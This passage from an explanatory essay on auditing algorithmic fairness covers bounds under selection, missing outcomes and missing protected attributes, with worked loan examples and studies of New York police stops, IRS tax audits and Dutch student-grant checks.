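Without the extra column, the upper limit was 60%. Adding the column lowers it because most flooded applicants would have a flag in either group, so fewer applicants can be paired as in World 3. The bounds would narrow to a single value if the flag rate in every row were 0% or 100% in at least one of the groups. Narrowing the bounds this way doesn't require a monotonicity assumption, but it still requires that there be no hidden confounding within each row.

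The column must describe something that group membership does not influence. Income would predict flags well, but group membership may affect it. If it does, comparing only people with the same income would hide part of the influence the auditor wants to measure.

### Randomised decisions and natural experiments

A lender could also randomise some of its decisions and record the probability of approval. Suppose it approves each flagged applicant with a 10% chance, and 20 of the 200 in group 1 receive a loan this way. Each of the 20 represents ten flagged applicants, so if 12 repay, the lender can estimate that about 120 of the 200 would have repaid. Because approval was random, hidden causes don't bias this estimate, though a sample of 20 leaves a large margin of error.

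*COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026) applies this idea to systems that recommend new connections on a social network. The system shows some recommendations at random and logs the probability of showing each one. Li and Zou can then estimate how much a recommendation increases the chance that a connection forms, and compare that increase between groups. Ordinary logs can mislead because a group that sees fewer recommendations will also form fewer connections. In tests on two real data streams and one synthetic stream, the method reduced the worst temporary disparities but modestly lowered the quality of the rankings.

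Randomisation still requires the assumptions that every recommendation has some chance of being shown and some chance of being left out, and that one user's recommendations have only limited effects on other users. More importantly for counterfactual fairness, Li and Zou vary what the platform does, not people's protected attributes. The lender's lottery likewise shows what a loan would do for a declined applicant in group 1, but not whether that applicant would have had a flag if they had been in group 0.

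Staged rollouts have the same limit. Suppose a lender introduces a new model in half of its branches. The gap between groups rises from 15 to 20 points in those branches and from 15 to 16 in the others. If the gap would otherwise have changed equally in both sets of branches, the new model added four points. This is good evidence about the effect of replacing the old model, but it doesn't explain the 15-point gap that existed under the old model.

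Decision thresholds also create natural experiments. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 600, applicants who score 599 and 600 are probably very similar, so comparing their later finances shows how a loan affects people near the cut-off. The comparison reveals little about the effect on someone who scores 450. Thresholds also cannot reveal the effect of race or sex, because neither changes at a cut-off. Age is a partial exception. If a lender applies a different rule from the age of 60, comparing applicants just above and below that age can reveal the rule's direct effect, but not how age shaped their records over their lifetimes.

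Experiments on the upstream process are more relevant. *Probabilities of Causation* shows how to combine such an experiment with a log, and that the two together can narrow the bounds when neither would do so alone. Let $r_0$ be the flag rate that an experiment would find if it placed everyone in group 0. The share of flagged applicants in group 1 who would have had no flag in group 0 is then between

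$$\max\left\{0,\;\frac{P(W{=}1)-r_0}{P(A{=}1,W{=}1)}\right\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\left\{1,\;\frac{1-r_0-P(A{=}0,W{=}0)}{P(A{=}1,W{=}1)}\right\}.$$

If $r_0$ is 20%, as in Worlds 2 and 3, the share is between 50% and 100%. If $r_0$ is 30%, as in World 1, the share can still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the same number of people would be flagged in either group, but they might be different people. Adding monotonicity makes the share exactly 50% when $r_0$ is 20% and exactly 0% when it is 30%.

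Nobody can run this experiment on race or sex, but a narrower one may be possible. Researchers could give credit bureau staff identical disputed debts with randomly assigned names and see how often they record a flag. If staff flagged debts under names associated with group 1 three percentage points more often, the auditor would know that at least 3% of those decisions depended on the name. That would identify one part of the upstream influence without any assumption about confounding. It would not cover whatever made disputed debts more common in one group, and the auditor would need a reason to think that the bureau's staff treat the lender's applicants the same way.

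## What if people or outcomes are missing from the log?

So far, we have assumed that the loan log includes everyone who applied. Suppose a clerk turned away another 100 members of group 1 before the model could score them. The model approved 300 of the 500 people it scored in group 1, and it might have approved anywhere from none to all of the missing 100. Its approval rate among all 600 applicants in group 1 therefore lies between 50% (300/600) and 66.7% (400/600). Group 0's rate is still 80%, so the gap lies between 13.3 and 30 percentage points instead of exactly 20.

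Missing applicants also widen the range for counterfactual claims. With them included, group 1's flag rate could be anywhere from 33.3% to 50%. If there is no confounding, the share of decisions that depend on group membership is then between 13.3% and 70%, instead of between 20% and 60%.

These figures describe the model. If the claim is about the lender as a whole, the clerk's refusals count as decisions, so group 1's approval rate is exactly 50% and the gap exactly 30 points.

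### How selection creates or hides a gap

If the clerk had instead turned away 125 of the 200 flagged applicants in group 1, the log would contain 375 people from that group. The model would have approved 300 of them, or 80%, the same as in group 0, so the log would show no gap even though the model was unchanged.

Selection can also create a gap. The second lender described earlier approves 400 of the 500 applicants in each group. If its staff steered 250 unflagged members of group 1 to a different loan, the log would show 150 approvals out of 250 for that group, or 60%. The approval rates would match the first lender's.

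An auditor who knows how many people are missing can calculate bounds, but a log rarely records that number. Working out how many missing people would change the conclusion can still be useful. For missing members of group 1 to explain the whole 20-point gap, the clerk would have had to turn away at least 500 whom the model would have approved.

Who counts as missing is also not obvious. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a firm that women know not to apply to. Its hiring may look fair among its applicants because its reputation has already changed who applies. An auditor therefore has to choose a reference population, such as everyone who applied or everyone who might have applied to a similar firm.

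### People whom the police let pass

The New York police stop records described earlier have no rows for people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, study how this affects estimates of racial bias in the use of force. They count each time an officer sees a civilian as an encounter, and ask what would have happened if the officer had instead seen a civilian of another race, at the same place and time, behaving the same way. This comparison leaves out any bias in earlier decisions, such as where to send patrols.

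In this invented example, officers see 200 minority civilians and 200 white civilians in comparable circumstances. They stop anyone whose conduct is serious, but stop only minority civilians for minor conduct.

| Encounter | Seen | Stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, serious conduct | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Minority, minor conduct | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| White, serious conduct | 100 | 100 | 30 |
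| White, minor conduct | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Officers used force against 50 of the 200 minority civilians they saw and 30 of the 200 white civilians. But the records cover only the 300 stops. They show force in 25% of minority stops (50 of 200) and 30% of white stops (30 of 100), which looks like bias against white people. The minor stops hide the bias against minority civilians by lowering the average rate of force in minority stops.

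Knox and colleagues correct for this with ρ, the share of recorded minority stops in which officers would have let a white civilian pass. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the recorded rates of force in minority and white stops. If white civilians had been in the place of the stopped minority civilians, officers would have stopped only a share 1 − ρ of them, and used force in those stops at the rate $f_0$. The effect of race on force among stopped minority civilians is therefore

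$$f_1-(1-\rho)f_0.$$

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is 25% − 0.5 × 30% = 10 percentage points.

The effect across all recorded stops, including those of white civilians, has only bounds. To calculate it, we need q, the rate at which officers would use force against minority civilians in the serious encounters alone. If the records don't separate serious stops from minor ones, the auditor knows only that

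$$f_1\;\le\;q\;\le\;\min\{1,\;f_1/(1-\rho)\}.$$

Here q lies between 25% and 50%. At the lower end, officers use force equally often in both kinds of stop, and at the upper end they use it only in serious ones. The effect across all 300 stops is therefore between 5 and 13.3 points, and the true effect is 10 points.

These results need four assumptions. The first is that officers never use force without recording a stop. The second is that they never stop a white civilian whom they would have let pass had that person belonged to a minority. The third is that force is at least as common in encounters where officers would stop a civilian of any race as in those where they would stop only minority civilians. The fourth is that race is as good as random among encounters with the same recorded context (no confounding). Knox and colleagues say that without this last assumption, the range of possible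 effects would be too wide to be informative.

### The New York estimates

Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had analysed the same records by comparing rates of force among people officers had stopped. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in this period. The usual comparison gives an estimate of about 10% for the share of these uses that would not have happened to white civilians, and the corrected estimate is 39%.

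For Hispanic civilians, the usual comparison with a full set of controls finds about 15 extra uses of force per 1,000 stops, while the bounds are 79 to 88. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) explain in *Corrigendum* that a coding error set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in the published bounds for Black civilians. They report that correcting it changes the numbers slightly but none of the conclusions.

The bounds are narrow because Knox and colleagues fix ρ in advance at 0.32, a value from an earlier study that compared stops with previous arrests. Stop records alone provide almost no information about ρ, since any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 could have produced them. A second estimate uses how often stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime, which was 3.8% for white suspects and 2.5% for Black suspects. If the additional stops of Black suspects never found anything, they would have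 to make up at least 1 − 2.5/3.8 = 34% of all stops of Black suspects to explain the difference.

Two different methods give similar values of ρ, which is reassuring, but the estimate of discriminatory force depends heavily on ρ. The correction is proportional to ρ, so halving ρ would lower the estimate from 39% to about 25%.

### Replies and later work

*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) responds to a paper by Gaebler and five coauthors, which argued that concerns about this selection problem "may be misplaced". According to the response, that paper assumes subset ignorability, which means that among stopped people with the same recorded characteristics, race is unrelated to how officers would treat them as members of either group. Knox and colleagues object that this assumption would usually require different biases to cancel out exactly.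 If officers never single out white civilians for stops, the assumption would require officers to be equally violent in serious and minor stops.

I think the two sides partly answer different questions. Gaebler and coauthors imagine perceived race changing after the stop, while Knox and colleagues' main estimates also let race affect the stop itself. If the records in the example listed each person's conduct, an auditor could compare serious stops alone and find force in 40% of minority stops and 30% of white ones. That comparison correctly answers Gaebler and coauthors' question for serious stops, but it leaves out the 100 minor stops, which would not have happened to white civilians.

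Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, warn that an effect among stopped people can even have the opposite sign from the effect among everyone whom officers see. They prefer to estimate a ratio of risks across all encounters:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{f_1}{f_0}\times\frac{\text{odds that a stop involves a minority civilian}}{\text{odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian}}.$$

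In the example, the recorded ratio is 25/30, or 0.83. Minority civilians are involved in two-thirds of stops and half of encounters, so the odds that a civilian is a minority are 2 among stops and 1 among encounters. Multiplying the recorded ratio by 2/1 gives a corrected ratio of 1.67, which matches the true rates of 25% and 15%. This method drops two of the four assumptions, those about stops of white civilians and about which encounters are more violent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the usual comparison may understate the effect of race in the New York records by a factor of 10 or more.

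The odds of an encounter are the weak point because nobody counts the people officers see. Zhao and colleagues instead use survey data on the population and on contact with the police, and test how much errors in those data affect the results. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures this way because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

Cooper, Duarte and coauthors, who include Knox and Mummolo, later tested which assumptions matter most in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (2026). They used an updated version of the autobounds software to recalculate the effect of being Black rather than white on the chance of any force, without control variables and with ρ fixed at 0.32.

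| Change to the assumptions | Effect on the chance of force, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6 to 12.1 |
| Force may be more common in discretionary stops | 7.4 to 12.1 |
| Any number of white stops may be discriminatory | −23.7 to 20.7 |
| At most 5% of white stops may be discriminatory | 2.0 to 20.7 |

The conclusion therefore holds without the assumption about violence, but it requires a limit on discriminatory stops of white civilians. Such stops are plausible if, for example, officers suspect white people in mostly Black neighbourhoods of buying drugs. Knox and colleagues checked this in the original study by excluding stops for suspected drug deals, and found similar results.

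All four rows still require race to be as good as random among encounters. That can fail even when officers ignore race. One such officer might use force in 30% of stops and another in 10%, with each stopping 100 people. If 60 of the first officer's stops but only 40 of the second's involve minority civilians, the combined records show force in 22% of minority stops and 18% of white stops.

Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, allow for both problems in the New York records. They first assume a level of discrimination in stops, then limit how much the odds of meeting a minority civilian can vary between encounters in the same patrol context. At plausible levels of discrimination in stops, they find a large disparity in force, but modest variation in those odds could explain it without any discrimination in force. Census data show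 that most patrol areas are racially mixed enough for this much variation to be possible, though Leavitt and colleagues don't claim that it occurred. Given their result, I am more confident that the records hide a large disparity than that discrimination in the use of force caused it.

Better records would remove some of this uncertainty. For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose randomly sampling cars that pass highway cameras and matching their number plates to police records. A lender could log every enquiry and unfinished application, although people who never approached it would still be missing.

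### Why missing outcomes matter for some claims

The log also lacks outcomes for the 300 people the lender declined. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) that evaluating a model only on people with recorded outcomes can be highly misleading, especially about fairness.

Selective labels affect measures such as equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. They do not affect overall approval rates or counterfactual fairness as defined here, because both depend on decisions and not on repayments.

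Suppose 90% of approved applicants in each group repay, which is 360 people in group 0 and 270 in group 1. If none of the declined applicants would have repaid, the lender approved everyone who would repay. If all of them would have repaid, the lender approved 360 of the 460 people who would repay in group 0 and 270 of the 470 in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, everyone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
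| Repayment rate, approved applicants | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Approval rate, people who would repay | 78% to 100% | 57% to 100% | −22 to 43 points |

The first two rows can be calculated without the missing outcomes. In the third row, even the direction of the gap is unknown. Calculating that row from the approved applicants alone would not reveal it, because everyone in that sample received a loan, so both rates would be 100% for any lender.

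One solution is to assume that the log records everything that influenced both the decision and repayment. The auditor can then predict the missing outcomes from those of similar people who received loans. Coston and colleagues make this assumption when they search for models that perform about as well as an existing one but treat groups more equally. This approach is hard to apply to our lender, which never approved anyone with a flag, so the auditor has no similar cases to learn from.

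Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy developed bounds for cases where hidden factors influence both the decision and the outcome. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach as limiting how far average outcomes can differ between people who received different decisions. The auditor can then bound a model's accuracy or fairness without knowing every missing outcome.

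As a simple limit of this kind for the loan log, suppose declined applicants would have repaid at a rate no higher than the 90% among approved applicants and no more than 40 points below it. The lender then approved 80% to 88% of the people in group 0 who would repay, and 60% to 73% of those in group 1. The gap is now between 7 and 28 points, so its direction is clear. An auditor would need outside evidence for the 40-point limit, such as results from the lottery for flagged applicants described earlier.

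### Can a better model exist if outcomes are missing?

Missing outcomes also make it harder to tell whether a lender could have used a fairer model. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the accuracy–fairness frontier in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A model is on this frontier if no other model can improve on its accuracy for either group, or on its fairness, without doing worse on another of these three measures.

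Both the model's position and the frontier depend on the missing outcomes, so an auditor has to compare them under the same assumption about those outcomes. Liu and colleagues solve this problem without restricting why outcomes are missing, for the case where accuracy is the share of correct decisions and fairness is the difference in approval rates. If the current model is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

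Suppose a lender approves 20 people with a certain record in each group, and 15 of the 20 default in each. Declining all of them would reduce the lender's mistakes from 15 to 5 per group, the 5 being people who would have repaid. If the groups are the same size, the gap in approval rates would not change. The auditor knows these people's outcomes because the lender approved them, and so needs no assumption about anyone the lender declined.

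Most cases are less clear. If the improvement involves approving people the lender now declines, it may depend on outcomes nobody has observed. Liu and colleagues get a unique frontier only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what it would have been.

### When past decisions shape the data

The problem can grow over time because earlier decisions determine which outcomes a lender can learn from. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the whole population. A system that aims for equality among the people it accepts can therefore learn to meet that goal by changing whom it accepts, while a disparity remains in the whole population.

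Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions can introduce a different error. Let $r_g$ be the share of group g that the lender declines, and let $\varepsilon_g$ be the average amount by which its predictions overstate repayment among those people. Valdrighi and colleagues show that, for the gap in the share of each group that would repay,

$$\text{estimated gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1\varepsilon_1-r_0\varepsilon_0),$$

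where each gap is group 1's rate minus group 0's. In the loan log, $r_0$ is 20% and $r_1$ is 40%. If the predictions overstate repayment by 10 points in both groups, the error in the gap is 4 − 2 = 2 points in group 1's favour. Equal prediction errors therefore do not cancel out, because the lender has to guess twice as many outcomes in group 1.

Valdrighi and colleagues use the outcomes of previously accepted people to limit this error, and train a system that keeps accepting a range of people so that it can learn about them. In partly simulated environments, it performed about as well as a system with access to every outcome. But the method assumes that decisions are unrelated to outcomes among people with the same recorded characteristics. If a loan officer had also used an unrecorded impression of applicants, those accepted would be a poor guide to those declined.

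### Using data from before a treatment existed

Byun and colleagues avoid that assumption by using records from a time when nobody could receive the treatment. They ask how often doctors treat patients who would otherwise die or suffer some other serious harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug, but data from before the drug existed show how often similar patients died.

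Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50 of the 100. Even if those 50 include all 10 patients who would have survived anyway, the other 40 needed treatment. The treatment rate among patients who needed it is therefore between 40/90 (44%) and 50/90 (56%).

The main theorem applies this reasoning, which uses the Fréchet inequalities again, to patients with each set of recorded characteristics x. Let t(x) be the treatment rate after the drug becomes available and m(x) the death rate before. If T = 1 means that a patient received the drug and Y(0) = 1 means that they would die without it, then

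$$\frac{\max\{0,\;t(x)+m(x)-1\}}{m(x)}\;\le\;P(T{=}1\mid Y(0){=}1,x)\;\le\;\frac{\min\{t(x),\;m(x)\}}{m(x)}.$$

Averaging these bounds over the characteristics of patients who died before the drug existed gives bounds for the whole group. This does not require assuming a limit on hidden confounding.

Recorded characteristics such as age can greatly narrow the range of possible treatment rates among patients who need a drug. If 30 of 100 patients would die without the drug and doctors treat 30, the overall figures allow any rate from 0% to 100%. But suppose 27 of the 30 older patients would die without it and 15 of them receive it, while only 3 of the 70 younger patients would die without it and 15 receive it. Doctors must then have treated 12 to 15 of the older patients who needed the drug and 0 to 3 of the younger ones, so the overall rate is between 40% (12/30) and 60% (18/30).

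The theorem replaces the usual assumption about confounding with assumptions about time. For patients with the same recorded characteristics, the risk without treatment must be the same in both periods, and the mix of patients in need must stay the same within each group. A vaccination campaign or new variants of a virus could make either assumption false.

Byun and colleagues used their framework to study Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. They found racial inequity in who received it and concluded that hidden factors as strong as important recorded ones could not explain it. They reached this conclusion with a version of the method that assumes a limit on hidden confounding, so the earlier objection to judging hidden factors by recorded ones applies. They also compared groups of patients with the same need, so the result does not show whether a particular patient would have received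 the drug had their race been different.

A lender would need records from an earlier period when it approved everyone, because there were no repayments to observe before it offered loans.

### Small errors in the records

Even recorded outcomes can mislead. Fawkes and colleagues examine three problems: selection, outcomes that poorly measure what matters, and other policies that change the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest may cause some of the defaults that later seem to justify denying that group loans. They reviewed 14 standard fairness datasets and judged that about 85% had a selection problem and all had at least one of the three.

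They then used autobounds to calculate how much several fairness measures could change as these problems became worse. Realistic errors could make the bounds so wide that the measure was uninformative. Measures were generally more fragile the more they depended on outcomes. Equality of approval rates was the most robust, and measures of whether predictions come true equally often in each group were the most fragile.

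For example, suppose up to 5% of the loan log's repayment records for approved applicants in each group are wrong. The true repayment rate in each group could then be anywhere from 85% to 95%, so although both recorded rates are 90%, the true rates could differ by up to 10 points in either direction. The recorded gap in approval rates would still be exactly 20 points because it does not use repayment records, but the clerk's 100 missing applicants mean the true gap could be anywhere from 13.3 to 30 points.

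## What if the log lacks the protected attribute?

The calculations so far have used the protected attribute, which many operators' logs lack. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that US rules at the time let lenders collect race or ethnicity from applicants for mortgages, but not for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Health insurers and hospitals lack this information for most of their patients, because it is expensive to collect and many people fear that giving it will lead to discrimination.

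An applicant without a group label still appears in the log with an input and a decision, unlike the applicants the clerk turned away. But without the labels, we can only put bounds on even the gap between groups, not calculate it exactly.

### A hundred missing labels

Suppose 25 approved and 25 declined applicants in each group left the question about group membership blank.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | No label |
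|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 375 | 275 | 50 |
| Declined | 75 | 175 | 50 |

If the 50 unlabelled approvals all belong to group 0 and the 50 unlabelled refusals all belong to group 1, the approval rates are 85% and 55%, and the impact ratio is 0.65. If the groups are reversed, the rates are 75% and 65%, and the ratio is 0.87. The true ratio is 0.75. With a tenth of the labels missing, an auditor can't tell whether the lender meets the 0.8 rule of thumb. Knowing that each group has 500 members would not help, because the groups are that size in both cases.

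The auditor could leave out the unlabelled people, as New York City's example of a hiring disclosure does, and would get a ratio of 0.73. That is close to the true ratio here, but the method assumes that people who leave the question blank have the same approval rate as the rest of their group. If people who expect a refusal are more reluctant to state their race, the error could be much larger.

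Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether missing demographic labels change which method an audit recommends. Each simulated audit compared five ways of training or adjusting a model on US census survey data and recommended one. Hiding some or all of the labels from these methods changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%, though the reruns also drew different samples of the data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, but two of the five methods then produced the same model as ordinary training. Treating identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

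Tomar concludes that an audit should disclose nine things:

- the methods it compared, its rule for choosing between them, and which of them made identical predictions
- how much its results change in a rerun, how many labels it had, and whether some groups lost more labels than others
- the gaps between combined categories such as race and sex together, the accuracy for the worst-served subgroup, and how often the identity of that subgroup changes

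This is a sensible list, but Tomar always used the complete labels to evaluate the models, so the experiments show how missing labels affect the choice of method, not how uncertain they make the gap. I would add a tenth item, the lowest and highest gaps that the missing labels allow. An auditor can calculate both by hand from the number of unlabelled people who received each decision.

### Guessing the group from a name and an address

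If the log has no labels at all, auditors often infer them. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on how common a person's surname is in each racial group with figures on the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Suppose the two groups of borrowers are equally large, a surname is three times as common in group 1 as in group 0, and members of group 1 are twice as likely to live in a certain neighbourhood. The odds that someone with that surname in that neighbourhood belongs to group 1 are then 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. Multiplying the two figures assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is false if families with the same surname tend to live near each other.

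Kallus and colleagues report that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in the analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

The auditor still has to turn these probabilities into a gap between groups. Suppose the lender's 1,000 applicants live in two neighbourhoods, North and South. The census shows that 80% of people in North belong to group 0 and 80% of people in South belong to group 1. The lender sees only the last column of this table.

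| | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 324 of 400 | 66 of 100 | 390 of 500 |
| South | 76 of 100 | 234 of 400 | 310 of 500 |

The auditor can assign each applicant to their most likely group and compare North's approval rate of 78% with South's 62%, a gap of 16 points. Alternatively, the auditor can use the probabilities as weights, so that each applicant from North counts as 0.8 of a member of group 0 and 0.2 of a member of group 1. This gives approval rates of 74.8% and 65.2%, a gap of 9.6 points. Both estimates are below the true gap of 20 points because neither method accounts for the difference between the groups within each neighbourhood.

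Using the most likely labels can also overstate the gap. If the lender's decisions had depended only on neighbourhood, the last column could have been the same, with 78% of both groups approved in North and 62% in South. The true gap would then have been 9.6 points, so the weighted estimate would have been right and the most likely labels would have given too large a gap. Kallus and colleagues cite two studies in which inferred race tended to overstate disparities in mortgage data. An auditor who has only the last column cannot tell whether an estimate is too high or too low.

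### Bounds from two datasets

Kallus and colleagues treat a missing protected attribute as a problem of combining two datasets. The lender's log has names, addresses and decisions, and the census has names, addresses and race, but nothing links a person in one to a person in the other. For each neighbourhood, the auditor knows how many people the lender approved and how many belong to each racial group. The auditor doesn't know how many people in each group were approved, but the Fréchet inequalities give upper and lower bounds on that number.

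In North, the lender approved 390 people and only 100 residents belong to group 1, so between 290 and 390 of the approvals went to group 0. In South, group 0 received between 0 and 100 approvals. Group 0 therefore received between 290 and 490 of the 700 approvals, which puts the gap between −24 and +56 points. Without the neighbourhood column, an auditor who knew only that the groups were equally large could only place the gap between −60 and +60 points.

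In general, let V stand for the proxies, such as surname and address. The share of approved people with proxies v who belong to group a satisfies

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{1-P(A{=}a\mid v)}{P(\hat Y{=}1\mid v)}\right\}\;\le\;P(A{=}a\mid \hat Y{=}1,v)\;\le\;\min\left\{1,\;\frac{P(A{=}a\mid v)}{P(\hat Y{=}1\mid v)}\right\}.$$

Adding up the extremes over all values of the proxies gives sharp bounds on the gap between two groups. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the gap is identified only if, for essentially everyone, the proxies determine either the person's group or the decision. If decisions are assumed to be unrelated to group among people with the same proxies, the gap is also identified, and the weighted estimate is correct. They consider this assumption unrealistic, since a name and an address are unlikely to capture everything that links race to a lending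 decision.

Better proxies narrow the bounds. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group, with the same numbers of approvals, the gap would be between 6 and 26 points, and the auditor would know which group was worse off. These calculations also assume that applicants have the same racial mix as census residents, which will be false if a lender advertises mainly to one group.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race, so the results could be checked. They used 14,903 applications as the log and tried county, income and both together as proxies for race. All the intervals contained the true disparity, but they were wide and all included zero. County was a better proxy than income, and using both barely helped. They could not test BISG because the records have no names.

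They got clearer results for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between patients. They built a model that recommended a high or low dose, then asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. The data covered 4,891 patients whose correct dose doctors had already established. With two genes as proxies for race, the bounds showed that the model recommended a high dose less often to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who did. Adding current medications as a proxy showed that it did so more often for Black patients than for the rest. Even then, the comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear.

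The genes worked well because they help to predict both race and the right dose. Few lenders will have a proxy like that.

### Tax audits without race data

An auditor without strong proxies needs stronger assumptions. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record race, so they used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability π that each taxpayer was Black. They found the bounds of Kallus and colleagues largely uninformative here, because those bounds could not rule out a disparity in either direction.

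They instead calculated two estimates of the disparity, D, which is the audit rate for Black taxpayers minus the rate for everyone else. The probabilistic estimate uses π as a weight, as in the neighbourhood example. The linear estimate is the slope of a regression of audits on π, which amounts to asking how much the audit rate rises as the probability goes from 0 to 1. If A = 1 means that a taxpayer is Black and Ŷ = 1 means that the IRS audits them, then in a large sample the two estimates approach

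$$D_p=D-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,A\mid \pi)]}{\mathrm{Var}(A)},\qquad D_l=D+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,\pi\mid A)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}.$$

The covariance in the first formula is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same π. The covariance in the second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher π more often. If both are positive on average, the true disparity lies between the two estimates, and the probabilistic estimate is the lower one. If both are negative, the order reverses. The formulas also require the probabilities to be accurate, so that 30% of people with a π of 0.3 are Black.

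The loan example meets this condition if we count refusals instead of audits. In each neighbourhood, the lender declines group 1 more often, and within each group it declines people from South more often. The linear estimate is 16/0.6 = 26.7 points, and the true gap of 20 lies between the two estimates. Suppose instead that the lender had approved 80% of group 0 in both neighbourhoods, and that it had approved 55 of the 100 members of group 1 in North and 245 of the 400 in South. The condition would fail because the lender would approve members of group 1 more often in South than in North. The true gap would still be 20 points, but the estimates would be 6 and 16.7, both too low.

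Elzayn and colleagues therefore needed evidence about the two covariances. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race. Both covariances were clearly positive. They got similar results when they reweighted the sample to resemble the national population and when they used voter records from six other states.

Nationally, the two estimates of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. Black taxpayers were therefore audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Sampling error is tiny with this many returns, so nearly all of the range comes from not knowing which taxpayers are Black.

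The range is much more useful than one that includes zero, but it depends on the covariances having the right signs in every population where the method is used. Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the evidence supported both covariances having the right signs, and the disparity was between about 1.9 and 2.9 points. Among everyone else, the estimates were 0.10 and 0.18 points, but the researchers could not confirm the sign of the second covariance. In North Carolina, the true disparity for this group was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so 0.18 is not a safe upper limit.

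The selection process did not use race as an input and was automated for most claimants of the credit. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoid selective labels. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, Black taxpayers still faced more audits. In simulations, a system designed to find wrongly claimed credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while one designed to find the largest total underreporting selected them less often. Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy choice about which mistakes to pursue.

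### The Dutch student grants

The Netherlands obtained better data for its investigation of DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile scored each student from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Staff then chose students for home visits from the ranked lists.

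DUO did not have data on students' ethnic background, which EU privacy law restricts. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that earlier investigations had to rely on surnames and estimates. One, by the accounting firm PwC, used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. DUO then asked the national statistics office to link its records to data on where students and their parents were born. The office returned only group counts, rounded to the nearest ten, so that nobody could identify a student.

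Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses these counts. The table compares students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin in 2014.

| Stage | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| The profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff selected the student for a home visit | 6.2 |
| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

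Much of the disparity arose after the algorithm had rated the students, so an audit of the risk profile alone would have missed that part. Even among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggests that the working instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from visits.

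In *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), education ministry officials told the minister that the disparity now looked stronger than in PwC's study, though the two methods were not directly comparable. We would expect a neighbourhood proxy to give a weaker result if staff treated students differently within the same neighbourhood, as in the loan example.

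The risk profile gave the same rating to every student with the same education type, age band and distance band. The share of students with a migration background in each combination of these inputs was therefore enough to measure the disparity in ratings, without knowing any individual student's background. This is one of the rare cases in which two separate datasets identify the disparity. The inputs did not determine what the staff would do, so measuring the disparity in staff decisions required linked counts for each stage.

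The linked data could not show whether misuse was more common in one group, because DUO had looked for it more often among students with a non-European background and its random samples were too small to correct for that.

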